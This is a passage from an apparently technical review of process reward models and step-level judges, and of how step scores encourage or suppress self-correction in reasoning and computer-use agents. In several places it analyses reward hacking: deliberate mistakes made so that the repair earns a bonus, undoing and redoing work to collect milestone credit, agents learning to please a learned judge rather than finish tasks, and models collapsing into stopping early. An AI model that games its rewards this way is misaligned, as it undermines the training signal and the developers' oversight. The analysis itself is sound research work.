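The hindsight judge in *SCOPE-RL* follows a different rule. It reads the full output and has access to the right answer, but its "error" category covers only mistakes that the model does not explicitly correct. On a natural reading, this rule does not count step 3 as an error, because the model corrects it. Two judges can therefore follow their instructions, read the same later steps, and still give opposite verdicts on the same mistake.

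Xie and colleagues' prompt might also penalise exploration. Its list of flaws that a continuation may correct includes a "misleading direction" that began in the current step. If a model tries a reasonable approach, finds that it doesn't work and switches to another, the judge could mark the first attempt wrong even if every statement in it is true. The paper doesn't report how often this happens.

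The corrected labels agree better with human labels, but still only moderately well. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, accuracy on a set of human-labelled steps rose from 61–67% to 67–69% across seven models that wrote the continuations, so almost a third of the labels were still wrong.

Some of the remaining errors are correct steps that were labeled "wrong" because every continuation failed. Reading a failed continuation doesn't help much with these, since a later failure is no evidence against the step. To deal with them, Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the corrected labels and have it score the training steps. Where its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the score, then train again. They do this three times, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. This assumes that a confident disagreement usually means the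 label is wrong, which is plausible only if most labels are already right.

The table gives the PRMs' results on ProcessBench, averaged over its four problem sets.

| Training labels | 7B PRM: first mistakes found | 7B PRM: flawless solutions accepted | 1.5B PRM: first mistakes found | 1.5B PRM: flawless solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 20% | 71% | 17% | 70% |
| After the judge's corrections | 35% | 72% | 26% | 63% |
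| After repeated training | 47% | 74% | 31% | 63% |

Both PRMs became stricter on mistakes. The larger one didn't reject more flawless solutions, but the smaller one also became stricter on sound reasoning. Some of the F1 scores printed for the smaller PRM don't match the accuracies beside them, so its results deserve some caution. The larger PRM's average F1 rose from 30.4 to 44.3 with the judge's corrections and to 57.4 after repeated training. GPT-4o scored 61.9 as a prompted judge.

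The gain was smaller when the larger PRM chose among eight solutions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, but a majority vote reached 75.8%. Xie and colleagues didn't test the PRM as a training reward, and ProcessBench can't show how the PRM scores repairs.

### Reading a solution from the end

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, let the PRM itself use later steps. Their BiPRM scores each step twice. The forward pass reads the question and the steps in their usual order. The backward pass reads the question and then the steps in reverse, starting from the last one, so when it reaches step t it has seen the later steps but not the earlier ones. A small added network chooses a weight σ_t between 0 and 1 for each step, and the final score is

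r_t = σ_t × forward score + (1 − σ_t) × backward score.

On the counting problem, the backward pass reads the answer 67, the subtraction and the check before it reaches the claim in step 3 that the count is 83, so it has good evidence for rejecting that step. But when it scores the subtraction, it has read only the final answer and not the steps that produced the 83, so the forward pass has to supply that context.

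Averaged over 54 combinations of base model, training objective, solution writer and test set, BiPRM was 10.6% more accurate, in relative terms, than a forward-only PRM at choosing among finished solutions. On ProcessBench, the average F1 of a 1.5-billion-parameter version rose from 24.6 to 30.2. BiPRM needs about twice the computation, so Zhang, Gao and colleagues also compared it with the average of two separately trained forward PRMs. BiPRM did better in all twelve comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.1 percentage points, so extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain.

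The backward pass was more accurate on early steps and the forward pass on late ones. This makes sense for the early steps because the backward pass has read most of the solution by the time it reaches them. BiPRM learned to weight the two passes accordingly.

Their main example again involves a mistake that is already visible in the prefix. A sequence starts 1, 3, 7, 15, and one step of the solution is a guess that the nth term is 2n − 1. The forward PRM gives this step a perfect score of 1.00, and the backward PRM gives it 0.29. But the formula gives 5 for the third term, and the previous step had just calculated 7, so a better forward judge wouldn't have needed the later steps to catch the mistake.

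The experiments provide little evidence about repairs. Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained BiPRM on the Math-Shepherd data, which has Monte Carlo labels and solutions of about six steps. They also score a whole attempt by its lowest step score, so a PRM that gets better at flagging step 3 gives the counting solution a lower overall score.

### Before the later steps exist

During a search, the judge has to score the newest step before anything follows it. BiPRM's backward pass then processes only the question and that step. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend their judges for scoring finished episodes and consider them less suited to filtering actions while the agent is working. In the mug example, a search guided by JEV's prefix scores would favour putting the cold mug away and discourage taking it out again.

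Xie and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using later steps only to make the labels. The finished PRM scores each step from its prefix, so it can guide a search, but it can only learn verdicts that the prefix supports. It can learn to recognise double counting, for example, because the evidence is already there. If its labels relied on hindsight, such as the discovery that a particular file was irrelevant, it would at best learn how often similar files turn out to matter.

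False statements later in the solution can also mislead a judge that reads ahead. Suppose the model has reached 67 and then writes, "Wait, multiples of 6 are divisible by 2 or 3, so I shouldn't have subtracted them. The answer is 83." The claim about divisibility is true, but the conclusion is wrong. A judge that accepts this reasoning would reject the correct subtraction and approve the mistake.

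Xie and colleagues have some protection against this, because a continuation that ends at 83 has failed, so the judge never examines it. Their judge could still be misled if the model wrongly rejects a correct step but gets the right answer anyway. The *SCOPE-RL* judge can compare a supposed correction with the right answer. BiPRM has neither safeguard when it scores a new solution. Xie and colleagues do not report how often false corrections mislead their judge. One could measure this by adding a confident but false correction after a sound step and recording how far the step's score falls.

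## How step scores reward or discourage self-correction

A judge's error on a finished attempt affects only that attempt, but the same error in training changes how the model behaves on later problems. Training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several attempts at a problem and each attempt earns a reward. Attempts with above-average rewards become more likely, and the rest become less likely. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average. A right answer with a negative advantage becomes less likely, even if its reward is positive.

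### One reward for the whole attempt

A step-level judge could score three attempts at the counting problem by giving +1 for each right step and −1 for each wrong one. Attempt A is a correct five-step solution with no mistakes. Attempt B is the six-step solution with the repaired mistake. Attempt C makes the same mistake and answers 83 in its fourth step.

The mean step score is 1 for A and 0 for C. B's mean depends on how its steps are labeled. If everything after the mistake counts as wrong, B's mean is −1/3, which is lower than C's. Under the rules of Yang and colleagues, which count repairs as right, B's mean is 2/3.

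Training usually combines step scores with an outcome reward. For example, *SeekJudge* adds twice the mean step score to a score for the whole trajectory. The table uses the same weight of 2, with an outcome reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Attempt | Reward, later steps marked wrong | Advantage | Reward, repairs credited | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean, answers 67 | 3.00 | +1.89 | 3.00 | +1.22 |
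| B: repaired, answers 67 | 0.33 | −0.78 | 2.33 | +0.56 |
| C: unrepaired, answers 83 | 0.00 | −1.11 | 0.00 | −1.78 |
| Group average | 1.11 | | 1.78 | |

With the harsher labels, B's advantage is negative at any weight above 0.6, not just at 2, so training discourages B although its answer is right. Above 3, B's reward is lower than C's, so the model gets a higher reward by leaving the mistake uncorrected. With repairs credited, B's advantage in this group is positive at any weight.

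The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so a negative advantage makes the check and the subtraction less likely along with the mistake. By default, *SeekJudge* uses step scores in training only through their mean, and every step shares the resulting advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for dividing credit among steps, describes the same problem in agents, where one wrong tool call at turn 3 and the dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty.

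B can get a negative advantage even when repairs are credited, because the advantage also depends on the other attempts in the group. *SeekJudge* trains with GRPO, a common method that divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. If the group contains only A and B, both answers are right and only the step scores differ, so A gets +1 and B gets −1. This happens under both labelling rules and at any positive weight. In a group of only B and C, B gets the positive advantage even with the harsher labels, as long as the weight is below 3. The same reward can therefore encourage repairs on hard problems, where clean solutions are scarce, and discourage them on easy ones.

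Scores of ±1 also exaggerate the effect compared with real rewards. The step scores in *SeekJudge* run only from −0.15 to +0.15, so with a weight of 2 they change the reward by at most 0.3 in either direction. If the trajectory score is near 1 for a success and near 0 for a failure, a repaired success always gets a higher reward than a failure. The step scores matter mainly when several attempts get almost the same trajectory score, because dividing by the spread then magnifies small differences.

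Even this mild scheme can penalize exploration. *SeekJudge* gives −0.05 to a step that is "off path" and prompts the judge to consider whether an ideal agent who already knew the correct approach would have taken the step. Such an agent wouldn't have opened the irrelevant file in the coding task, so that step probably scores −0.05. Reverting a wrong edit scores +0.05.

Averaging also means that a step scored 0 can change the reward. An agent with four steps at +1 has a mean of 1. Adding one exploratory step scored 0 lowers the mean to 0.8 and, with a weight of 2, lowers the reward by 0.4. A reward based on the mean would therefore penalise the information-seeking that Fan and colleagues' 0 label is meant to protect. Summing the scores would make 0 neutral, but it would also let an agent earn more by taking more steps. *SeekJudge* averages the scores to prevent this.

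### Scores for individual steps

Training can also give each step its own advantage. A low score for step 3 then need not discourage the repair, because the model generates step 3 from steps 1 and 2, but generates step 4 from those steps plus the mistake. Training can make "the count is 83" less likely after step 2 and make a check more likely once the model has written 83. A low score for step 4, however, makes the model less likely to check after a mistake, when a check is useful. Training on one step can still affect the other, since the same parameters produce both.

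Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own score plus the scores of the steps that follow. The penalty on step 3 therefore counts against steps 1 to 3 but not steps 4 to 6. After writing 83, the model can either answer immediately or check and correct the count. The remaining scores add up as follows.

| Choice after step 3 | Later steps marked wrong | Repairs credited |
|---|---|---|
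| Answer 83 at once | −1 | −1 |
| Check, subtract 16, answer 67 | −3 | +3 |

With the harsher labels, stopping scores 2 points higher than repairing the mistake. An outcome reward of 1 for the right answer isn't enough to change this, because the repair then totals −2, still below the −1 for stopping. In general, if the repair takes k steps including the answer, the outcome reward must exceed k − 1 for the repair to score higher, so long, careful repairs need the largest outcome rewards.

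Stopping early can also increase the expected reward when the model hasn't made a mistake. If the reward is a sum of ±1 scores, any step more likely to be wrong than right has a negative expected score. If it is a mean, a model that has taken three easy, correct steps already has the maximum of 1, so a doubtful step can lower it but not raise it. The outcome reward is then the only incentive to continue, and it is weak when the model is unlikely to solve the problem. The small agent that gave up early in Fan and colleagues' tests would do well under such a reward.

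*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with the lowest score. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get 0 because they no longer affect the minimum. This is close to the weakest-link principle of Jia and colleagues. If repairs count as right, steps 1 to 3 of attempt B get −1 and the repair gets 0. The method wouldn't punish the repair, but only an outcome reward could encourage it.

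If everything after the mistake counts as wrong, four steps in B tie for the lowest score. The formula Cheng and colleagues use in practice gives more weight to lower scores and would split the penalty equally among the four, at −0.25 each. Checking and correcting would then total −0.75, compared with −0.5 for answering 83 immediately. The gap shrinks from 2 to 0.25, so an outcome reward of 1 is easily enough to make the repair worthwhile.

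Cheng and colleagues also saw models drift towards answers with one step or none, but for other reasons. In one version, the training method subtracted an average reward for every step, so an attempt with more steps lost more. As a hypothetical example, if two attempts each earn 0.6 in total and lose 0.1 per step, the one with three steps ends with 0.3 and the one with six ends with 0. A repaired solution is usually longer than a clean one, so this kind of baseline can penalize it even when every label is fair. The empty answers appeared because the PRM scored a remark such as "Thank you." with no information about whether a solution would follow.

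### The case for allowing mistakes in training

Some developers avoid step-level credit partly because they want the model to make mistakes and recover from them. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, makes this kind of argument against value functions, which estimate the chance of success from a given point.

Suppose the model has two possible next steps. One leads directly to the right answer, and the other contains errors. Even a perfect value function gives the flawed step a lower value, so it gets a negative advantage and training discourages it. Kimi Team argue that exploring this step is still extremely valuable. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that takes the wrong step and recovers can learn the whole pattern of trial and error. They want the model to learn to identify errors, backtrack and refine solutions, and care more about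 its success on new problems than its accuracy in training. They offer this argument as a hypothesis. They left out the value function, which also made training more efficient.

One reply is that step scores can penalise a mistake and still reward its repair. Suppose the chance of success falls from 0.7 to 0.4 when the model writes 83 and returns to 0.7 when the check exposes the double count. Credit based on the value function gives −0.3 to the mistake and +0.3 to the check, so the model learns to double count less often and to check when it has done so. A reward for the final answer alone gives the same positive advantage to every step of a successful attempt, including the mistake.

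The contrast also largely disappears when we average over many attempts. Suppose half the attempts write 83 and 30% of those end with the right answer, while 95% of the others do. (These rates are invented.) The average outcome reward is 0.625. An attempt that writes 83 and recovers has an advantage of +0.375, and one that doesn't recover has −0.625. Weighted by how often each happens, the average is

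0.3 × 0.375 − 0.7 × 0.625 = −0.325.

A perfect value function gives the step 0.3 − 0.625, also −0.325. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, make the general point that, in standard training, step advantages computed for the model's own behaviour lead to the same update as outcome rewards alone. Kimi Team use a somewhat different algorithm but note that its update resembles the standard one. So an outcome reward also discourages the wrong step on average, but more noisily. It encourages the step when the model recovers and discourages it more strongly when the model does not.

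What survives of the argument, I think it is fair to say, concerns practice.

A model can learn to repair double counting only from attempts that contain it. If training cuts the share of attempts that double count from 40% to 5%, the model has 50 chances per 1,000 attempts to learn the repair, down from 400. It may then lack the skill on harder problems, where mistakes become common again. Outcome rewards also make the mistake rarer, so they don't solve this problem. One alternative would be to start some attempts from a planted mistake, as Liao and colleagues did in their tests, and reward only what the model writes afterwards. The model could then practise repairs without being rewarded for the mistake.

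A more practical objection to value functions is that real ones are inaccurate. *VinePPO* reports that networks trained to estimate value frequently fail to identify which reasoning steps contribute to success. *InT* (2026) cites training instability and the computation needed to estimate step values. A network that fails to detect the double count can't penalise it, and may penalise the check instead.

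Kimi Team's own training uses no step-level judge, but it can still penalize repairs and detours because it rewards shorter solutions. The length reward runs from +0.5 for the shortest attempt in a group to −0.5 for the longest, and wrong answers get no more than 0. If we measure length by the number of steps, A gets 0, B gets −0.5 and C gets 0. With an invented weight of 1 on the length reward, B's total reward is 0.5, which equals the group average, so its advantage drops from +0.33 to 0. Kimi Team leave this reward out at the start of training and add it later.

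### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues propose that a step's reward should measure progress, the change in the chance of a right final answer. With q_t again as that chance after step t, and q_0 as its value before the first step, the reward is

q_t − q_(t−1).

When we add these rewards over an attempt of T steps, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total is

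q_T − q_0.

The table applies this to attempt B with invented chances, starting from 0.60. Its last two columns show variants that ignore falls.

| Step of attempt B | Chance of success afterwards | Progress | Rises only | New highs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 50 multiples of 2 | 0.65 | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2: 33 multiples of 3 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3: the count is 83 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
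| 4: the check | 0.70 | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 5: subtract 16 | 0.95 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6: the answer is 67 | 1.00 | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | | +0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The fall of 0.3 and the recovery of 0.3 cancel, so the detour doesn't lower B's total. The mistake still gets a negative score and the check a positive one. Attempt A also starts at 0.60 and ends at 1, so it gets the same total of 0.40, while C ends at 0 and gets −0.60. A and B tie only because we add the rewards. If we averaged them, B would get 0.067 and A 0.080, and the longer attempt would again be at a disadvantage.

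Every attempt at a problem starts with the same chance of success, so total progress rewards rank attempts exactly as the final answers do. Progress rewards matter because of how they divide credit among the steps. If the model repairs the double count and then fails because of an unrelated slip, the check still gets +0.30, whereas an outcome reward would count the failure against every step.

Setlur and colleagues also think that judging steps by correctness can be a mistake, because a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer. They agree with Kimi Team on this but draw the opposite conclusion about step rewards.

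As progress measured on the model's own behaviour adds nothing to outcome rewards on average, they measure it with a different model, which they call a prover. The choice of prover affects how much a repair earns. One option is a best-of-K prover, which writes K continuations and keeps the best. If selection is perfect, it succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^K.

With K = 4, the chances of success before and after the mistake rise from 0.70 and 0.40 to 0.99 and 0.87, so the mistake scores −0.12 and the check scores +0.12. With K = 32, the prover almost always succeeds from either point, so both scores are close to zero. Similarly, Monte Carlo labels barely penalize the mistake when the model that continues the solution is strong.

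A stronger prover can be useful on a harder problem. If a mistake lowers the model's own chance of solving the problem from 0.05 to 0.01, the drop is only 0.04, but the chance for a best-of-4 prover, which gets four attempts, falls from 0.19 to 0.04. Setlur and colleagues found that provers of intermediate strength worked best when the scores guided a search, and that a prover weaker than the model could also help.

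### Tests that bring bad news

A progress reward can still penalise a sensible exploratory step. Suppose the coding agent has made an edit that has a 70% chance of being right. If it submits the edit untested, it succeeds 70% of the time. If it runs the test first, it submits a correct edit with certainty, and when the test fails it finds the right fix half the time. Its chance of success is then

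0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

Testing is the better choice. If the agent tests half the time, its chance of success before choosing is 0.775. If the test passes, that chance rises to 1 and the step scores +0.225. If the test fails, the chance drops to 0.5 and the step scores −0.275, even though the decision to test was just as good.

Over many attempts, running the test scores an average of +0.075 and submitting without testing scores −0.075, so training should still favour testing. But the average helps little when the agent has only a few attempts at each task, or when someone uses the scores to discard individual steps. A judge could avoid the problem by scoring the decision to run the test before reading the result, which would give +0.075 every time. It would then need to score how the agent responded to the result separately.

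The judge's own errors can have a similar effect. In the counting problem, the check doesn't reduce the true chance of success, because the mistake is already there. But suppose the judge missed the double count and raised its estimate from 0.7 to 0.9 after step 3. When the check exposes the mistake, the judge lowers its estimate back to 0.7. The mistake therefore scores +0.2 and the check scores −0.2, so the check is penalized for exposing an error the judge missed.

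Instead of using a separate judge, some methods measure the model's confidence in the known right answer. *PACR* (2025) rewards steps that raise this confidence. It finds that attempts ending in the right answer contain a larger share of these steps than attempts ending in a wrong one. In one attempt, confidence rose sharply at the step that introduced a key formula for a cubic equation. These findings suggest that rising confidence is often a good sign, but they don't imply that a step that lowers it is bad. A model that begins a sound recheck of its answer may become less confident until the recheck is finished.

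### Mistakes made for the sake of the repair

Rewarding repairs too much creates the opposite problem, because the model can get a higher reward by making a mistake and fixing it. In the table for attempt B, counting only the increases in score gives a total of 0.70, compared with 0.40 for the clean solution. The extra 0.30 comes entirely from regaining the score lost to the mistake. A second mistake and repair of the same size would add another 0.30.

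Setlur and colleagues relate progress rewards to potential functions, an idea they credit to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning. A potential function assigns a number to each situation, and the extra reward for a step is the change in that number. If a model leaves a situation and comes back to it, the changes add up to zero. If the steps back were rewarded but the steps away were not penalized, the model could gain reward by going in circles.

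Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call the trick "pump-and-dump". Their reward tracks how likely the model considers the reference answer after each step, measured as a log-likelihood. To prevent the trick, they pay only for new highs. If ℓ_k is the log-likelihood after step k and h_(k−1) is the highest value before that step, the reward is

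g_k = max(0, ℓ_k − h_(k−1)).

The total is the highest value reached minus the starting value. A detour that stays below the previous high adds nothing, however often the model repeats it. The last column of the table applies this rule to the chances of success, and B again earns 0.40, the same as A.

This protection has drawbacks. The check in step 4 earns no reward because it only brings the chance back to 0.70. A model that reaches 67 and then wrongly changes its answer to 83 also keeps all its credit, since the highest value doesn't fall. Wang and colleagues rely on a separate outcome reward to penalise the wrong answer. They also add up the step rewards and apply one advantage to all the reasoning, so the mistake and the repair get the same score in training.

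A bonus for improving on a first answer raises the same issue. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a model answer twice and adds a bonus to the reward for the second answer:

α × (second reward − first reward).

The paper recommends an α above 1. The bonus is meant to stop the model from settling on one good answer and never learning to correct itself. It also heavily penalises changing a right answer to a wrong one. If a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and α = 2, a second answer scores 3 when it corrects a wrong first answer and 1 when it repeats a right one.

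This can encourage deliberate mistakes if training credits the first answer with both rewards and the bonus. A wrong answer followed by a right one then earns 3 in total, while two right answers earn 2. In general, the mistake earns more whenever α exceeds 1. If the bonus affects only the second answer, the model gains nothing by getting the first one wrong.

Rewarding repairs only when the final answer is right doesn't rule out deliberate mistakes either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends this condition for formatting rewards, after a model learned to collect them without solving the task. Applied to repairs, it would stop a model from collecting bonuses in failed attempts. But a model that can already solve the counting problem could still double count on purpose, correct itself and collect the bonus along with the reward for a right answer.

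The penalty for a mistake has to be at least as large as the total reward for repairing it. Summed ±1 scores don't meet this condition, because a mistake, a check and a correction score −1, +1 and +1. Adding these three steps to clean attempt A raises its total from 5 to 6, though it lowers the mean from 1 to 0.75. *SeekJudge* subtracts 0.05 for a wrong step and adds 0.05 for a correction, so the two cancel. If a later step relied on the wrong result, the penalty for the mistake is 0.15 and the agent loses 0.10 overall.

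*SeekJudge* may also let an agent raise its score by undoing and repeating work. It gives 0.15 for completing part of a task, and under its prompt a step that reverses progress counts as off path, which subtracts 0.05. If the judge applies these rules literally, an agent that finishes a subtask, undoes it and finishes it again could gain an extra 0.10, unless the judge treats the second completion as only a correction. The two extra steps would average 0.05 each, enough to raise the mean score of an attempt made up mostly of neutral steps.

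## What training experiments show

Suppose a model makes a mistake in 400 of 1,000 attempts and repairs 120 of those mistakes. After training with a step-level judge, it makes a mistake in 100 of 1,000 attempts and repairs 40. In this invented example, the number of repairs falls by two thirds, but the share of mistakes that the model repairs rises from 30% to 40%. The success rate also rises, mainly because mistakes become rarer. To show whether training has weakened self-correction, an experiment therefore has to report the share of mistakes the model repairs before and after training. Success rates or backtracking rates alone aren't enough.

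Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *S2R* that corrections became more common under step-level rewards. But their rewards came from known answers, and the worry about step-level judges is mostly that they will judge steps wrongly. The *SeekJudge* experiments used a learned judge but measured only task success.

### Corrections counted before and after training

Ma and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to solve maths problems in a fixed pattern. The model writes a complete solution, checks it and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "incorrect", it writes and checks another solution, repeating this until it accepts one. A step here is a whole solution or a whole check, much larger than a line of reasoning.

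The models learned the pattern by imitating between 3,100 and 4,600 examples, each with up to four solutions. The wrong solutions came from the models' own attempts. Training skipped these and taught the models to write only the checks and the final, correct solution, so they could learn to respond to mistakes without learning to make them.

Two versions of reinforcement learning followed. The outcome version gave the last solution +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. The step version scored every solution and every verdict this way.

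The step version also compared each step only with steps that had the same history of rewards. Suppose the first solution was wrong and the check caught it, which gives a history of −1, +1. If 30% of the solutions written after this history are right (an invented rate), their average reward is −0.4. A successful correction then has an advantage of +1.4 and a failed one −0.6, ignoring a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. None of this credit goes back to the wrong first solution, so the model can't gain by making a mistake in order to fix it.

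The table gives the results for two of the models, in per cent.

| Model and training | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers spoiled | Wrong answers that the check caught | Accurate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, imitation only | 20.0 | 8.4 | 81.9 | 58.3 |
| with step rewards | 22.2 | 5.4 | 86.7 | 67.9 |
| with outcome rewards | 19.6 | 3.9 | 87.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, imitation only | 6.5 | 2.0 | 66.8 | 61.6 |
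| with step rewards | 12.2 | 1.5 | 64.8 | 74.6 |
| with outcome rewards | 13.6 | 1.0 | 70.1 | 66.5 |

Step rewards nearly doubled the Qwen2.5-Math model's correction rate and slightly raised the other model's. Outcome rewards did a little better on one model and a little worse on the other. These results show no sign that scoring steps suppresses self-correction.

After training with step rewards, the Qwen2.5-Math model caught 64.8% of its wrong answers, down from 66.8%, although its verdicts as a whole became much more accurate. If all the figures describe the same set of verdicts, the model now accepted about 77% of its right answers, up from 60%, so the gain came from rejecting fewer right answers. When most answers are right, a reward for accurate verdicts encourages a model to accept more of them, because a model that accepted everything would score well and catch no mistakes. Ma and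 colleagues similarly write that step-level supervision promotes accuracy "indiscriminately". The two-point drop could easily be chance, but the mechanism is plausible and would get stronger as the model improved.

The third model, Llama-3.1-8B, shows why counting attempts is misleading. After reinforcement learning, it wrote an average of 2.2 solutions to the easiest problems in MATH500, down from 3.3, and 5.3 to the hardest, up from 4.1. The drop on the easiest problems doesn't show that training made the model less willing to try again, because its accuracy on them rose from 81% to 93%.

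Outcome rewards and step rewards led to nearly the same average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks for both Qwen models. Llama averaged 40.3% with outcome rewards and 38.2% with step rewards. Ma and colleagues suggest that step rewards help weaker models and outcome rewards help stronger ones, but Llama doesn't fit this pattern well, since it started at about the same level as Qwen2-7B.

The experiment addresses a narrower question than the one raised by critics of step-level judges. Scoring against known answers never marks a successful correction as wrong, though a PRM trained on first-error labels might. The pattern also includes a check after every solution, so the model had little opportunity to stop checking, whereas a model that reasons freely can drop its checks if they earn low scores.

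### A learned judge in training

In the *SeekJudge* experiments, a 9-billion-parameter judge supplied the reward for agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. The judge reads a text summary of the whole trajectory, looks up details in individual screenshots, and then puts each step into one of nine classes.

| Class | What the agent does | Score | Error in the benchmark? |
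|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Completes part of the task by producing its end result | +0.15 | No |
| Correct decision | Picks the right one of several visible options, where the choice takes more than matching text | +0.10 | No |
| Error correction | Reverses an earlier wrong action | +0.05 | No |
| Neutral | Follows the correct workflow without fitting another class | 0 | No |
| Off path | Leaves the correct workflow, for example on a detour or as part of a wrong strategy | −0.05 | No |
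| Missed correction | Continues past a clear sign of trouble, such as an error message or an empty search result | −0.05 | No |
| Meaningless | Repeats an action after already seeing the identical result, when no later step needs it | −0.05 | Yes |
| Wrong action | Does something wrong that a later step uses or that makes the final result wrong | −0.15 | Yes |
| False claim | Declares an incomplete task finished, when no earlier wrong action caused the failure | −0.15 | Yes |

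This scheme rewards an agent for reversing a mistake and penalizes it for ignoring a warning. A harmless detour reduces the agent's reward by 0.05 in training but counts as a correct step in the benchmark, so a judge could get every benchmark label right and still discourage an agent from exploring.

A repaired attempt can also lose reward through the score for the whole trajectory. A small regression model calculates this score from several ratings, including how redundant the path was, and more redundancy can never raise it. *SeekJudge* fitted the regression to predict success, so redundancy may have little weight in practice.

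The benchmark, CUAStepBench, contains 278 trajectories from 177 applications, with a human label for each of the 5,634 steps. Annotators did not count harmless mistakes as errors, so only about 500 steps are labeled as errors. The team deliberately kept trajectories whose outcomes were hard to determine with its own pipeline, so the test is harder than typical use.

The 9-billion-parameter judge has an F1 of 38.0 on the error steps. It finds 33.1% of them, and 44.5% of the steps it flags are errors. The set has 500 errors, so the judge finds roughly 165 of them and wrongly flags roughly 205 sound steps. That is only about 4% of the sound steps, which outnumber the errors ten to one. The benchmark results don't show how many of the false flags fall on repairs or detours. A version of the judge that runs on two much larger models has an F1 of 45.7.

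The team trained two agent models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on three groups of tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks with rule-based checks of success. The groups cover the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and the operating system. Averaged over the six combinations of model and task group, agents trained with the judge had a success rate on the test tasks 3.3 percentage points higher than agents trained with the rule-based checks. This comparison tests the judge as a whole.

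The step scores got a test of their own in only one of the six settings, UI-TARS on Impress. These are the success rates on the test tasks:

| Reward | Test success |
|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 30.43% |
| Judge, pass or fail | 35.94% |
| Judge, continuous trajectory score | 33.62% |
| Continuous score plus mean step score | 38.84% |

Adding the mean step score raised success by 5.2 points over the continuous score, but by 2.9 over a pass-or-fail score. Success varied between repeated runs of the same set-up with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8. The larger gain is a little less than twice that, and the smaller is about equal to it. The step scores may well help, but results from one setting aren't enough to establish that.

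In a variant, a step's reward was the reward for the whole attempt plus twice the step's own score. Reversing a mistake therefore earned 0.10 more than a neutral step and 0.20 more than a detour. Compared with the default, test success changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Agent model | Chrome | Impress | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | −1.7 | +1.5 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.9 | −4.6 | +10.3 |

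The team concludes that there is no consistent gain. The average change is −1.6 points, and noise between runs alone would produce a standard error of about 1.15. The two largest changes, one a gain and one a loss, are both on the operating-system tasks. That group has only 12 test tasks, so each task is worth 8.3 points.

None of this measures self-correction. The nine classes would have made it easy to track how often the agent corrected an error and how often it missed a chance to, but the results include neither figure. They also can't show what happens when a judge marks repairs as wrong, because this judge is instructed to reward them.

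The set-up also limited the number of actions, which would have discouraged exploration under any judge. Each training attempt ended after 15 actions, and each test attempt after 25. An agent that spends six actions taking a detour and undoing it has few left to finish the task.

If someone does count corrections, the judge that supplies the reward shouldn't do the counting, because an agent could learn to produce steps that merely look like corrections. When the team trained Qwen with CUAJudge, a rival judge, the agent learned to satisfy the judge far more than it learned to do the tasks. The share of training attempts that passed the judge rose by 30.1 points, while the share that passed the rule-based check rose by only 5.1. With *SeekJudge*, the shares rose by 13.7 and 9.5 points.

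### Rewards that teach a model not to try

Cheng and colleagues saw step rewards change behaviour much more drastically. They trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to reward three Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When they summed the step rewards in the usual way, training collapsed almost immediately.

In one published nine-step training attempt, the model plans in the first three steps and carries out the solution in the other six. The PRM gave negative scores to four of the solution steps. Under summation, the planning steps had advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and every solution step had a negative advantage. Training on many such attempts taught the model to plan and then stop, because planning earned high scores and solving could lower them.

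This resembles the incentive to stop early that summed scores create. But the model stopped before making a mistake, so the collapse is direct evidence about attempting solutions and only indirect evidence about repairing them.

The sixth step of the same attempt was sound, and the PRM approved it, although it came after a mistake. Because the three steps after it were wrong, its advantage under summation was −0.54. With the minimum instead of the sum, its advantage was −0.21. All nine steps had negative advantages under the minimum, and the first wrong step had the largest penalty, −0.32. An outcome reward would treat a failed attempt in roughly the same way, but without singling out the step where it went wrong.

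With the minimum, PRM-based training took 30% as many training steps to reach about the same accuracy as training on final answers. The best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with most of its reward from the PRM and 10% from checks of final answers, and it averaged 53.3% over five maths benchmarks.

The effect on repairs is harder to determine from accuracy alone. Because the minimum gives a repair no credit even when the PRM scores it as right, a model could become more accurate by making fewer mistakes without getting better at fixing them. The PRM may also misjudge repairs, since it was trained on PRM800K.

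Cheng and colleagues also describe a collapse that the PRM didn't cause. Some very long, repetitive answers passed the automatic check of the final answer, and the outcome reward they received ruined the model within five updates. When a model stops reasoning well during training, its step scores aren't necessarily the cause.

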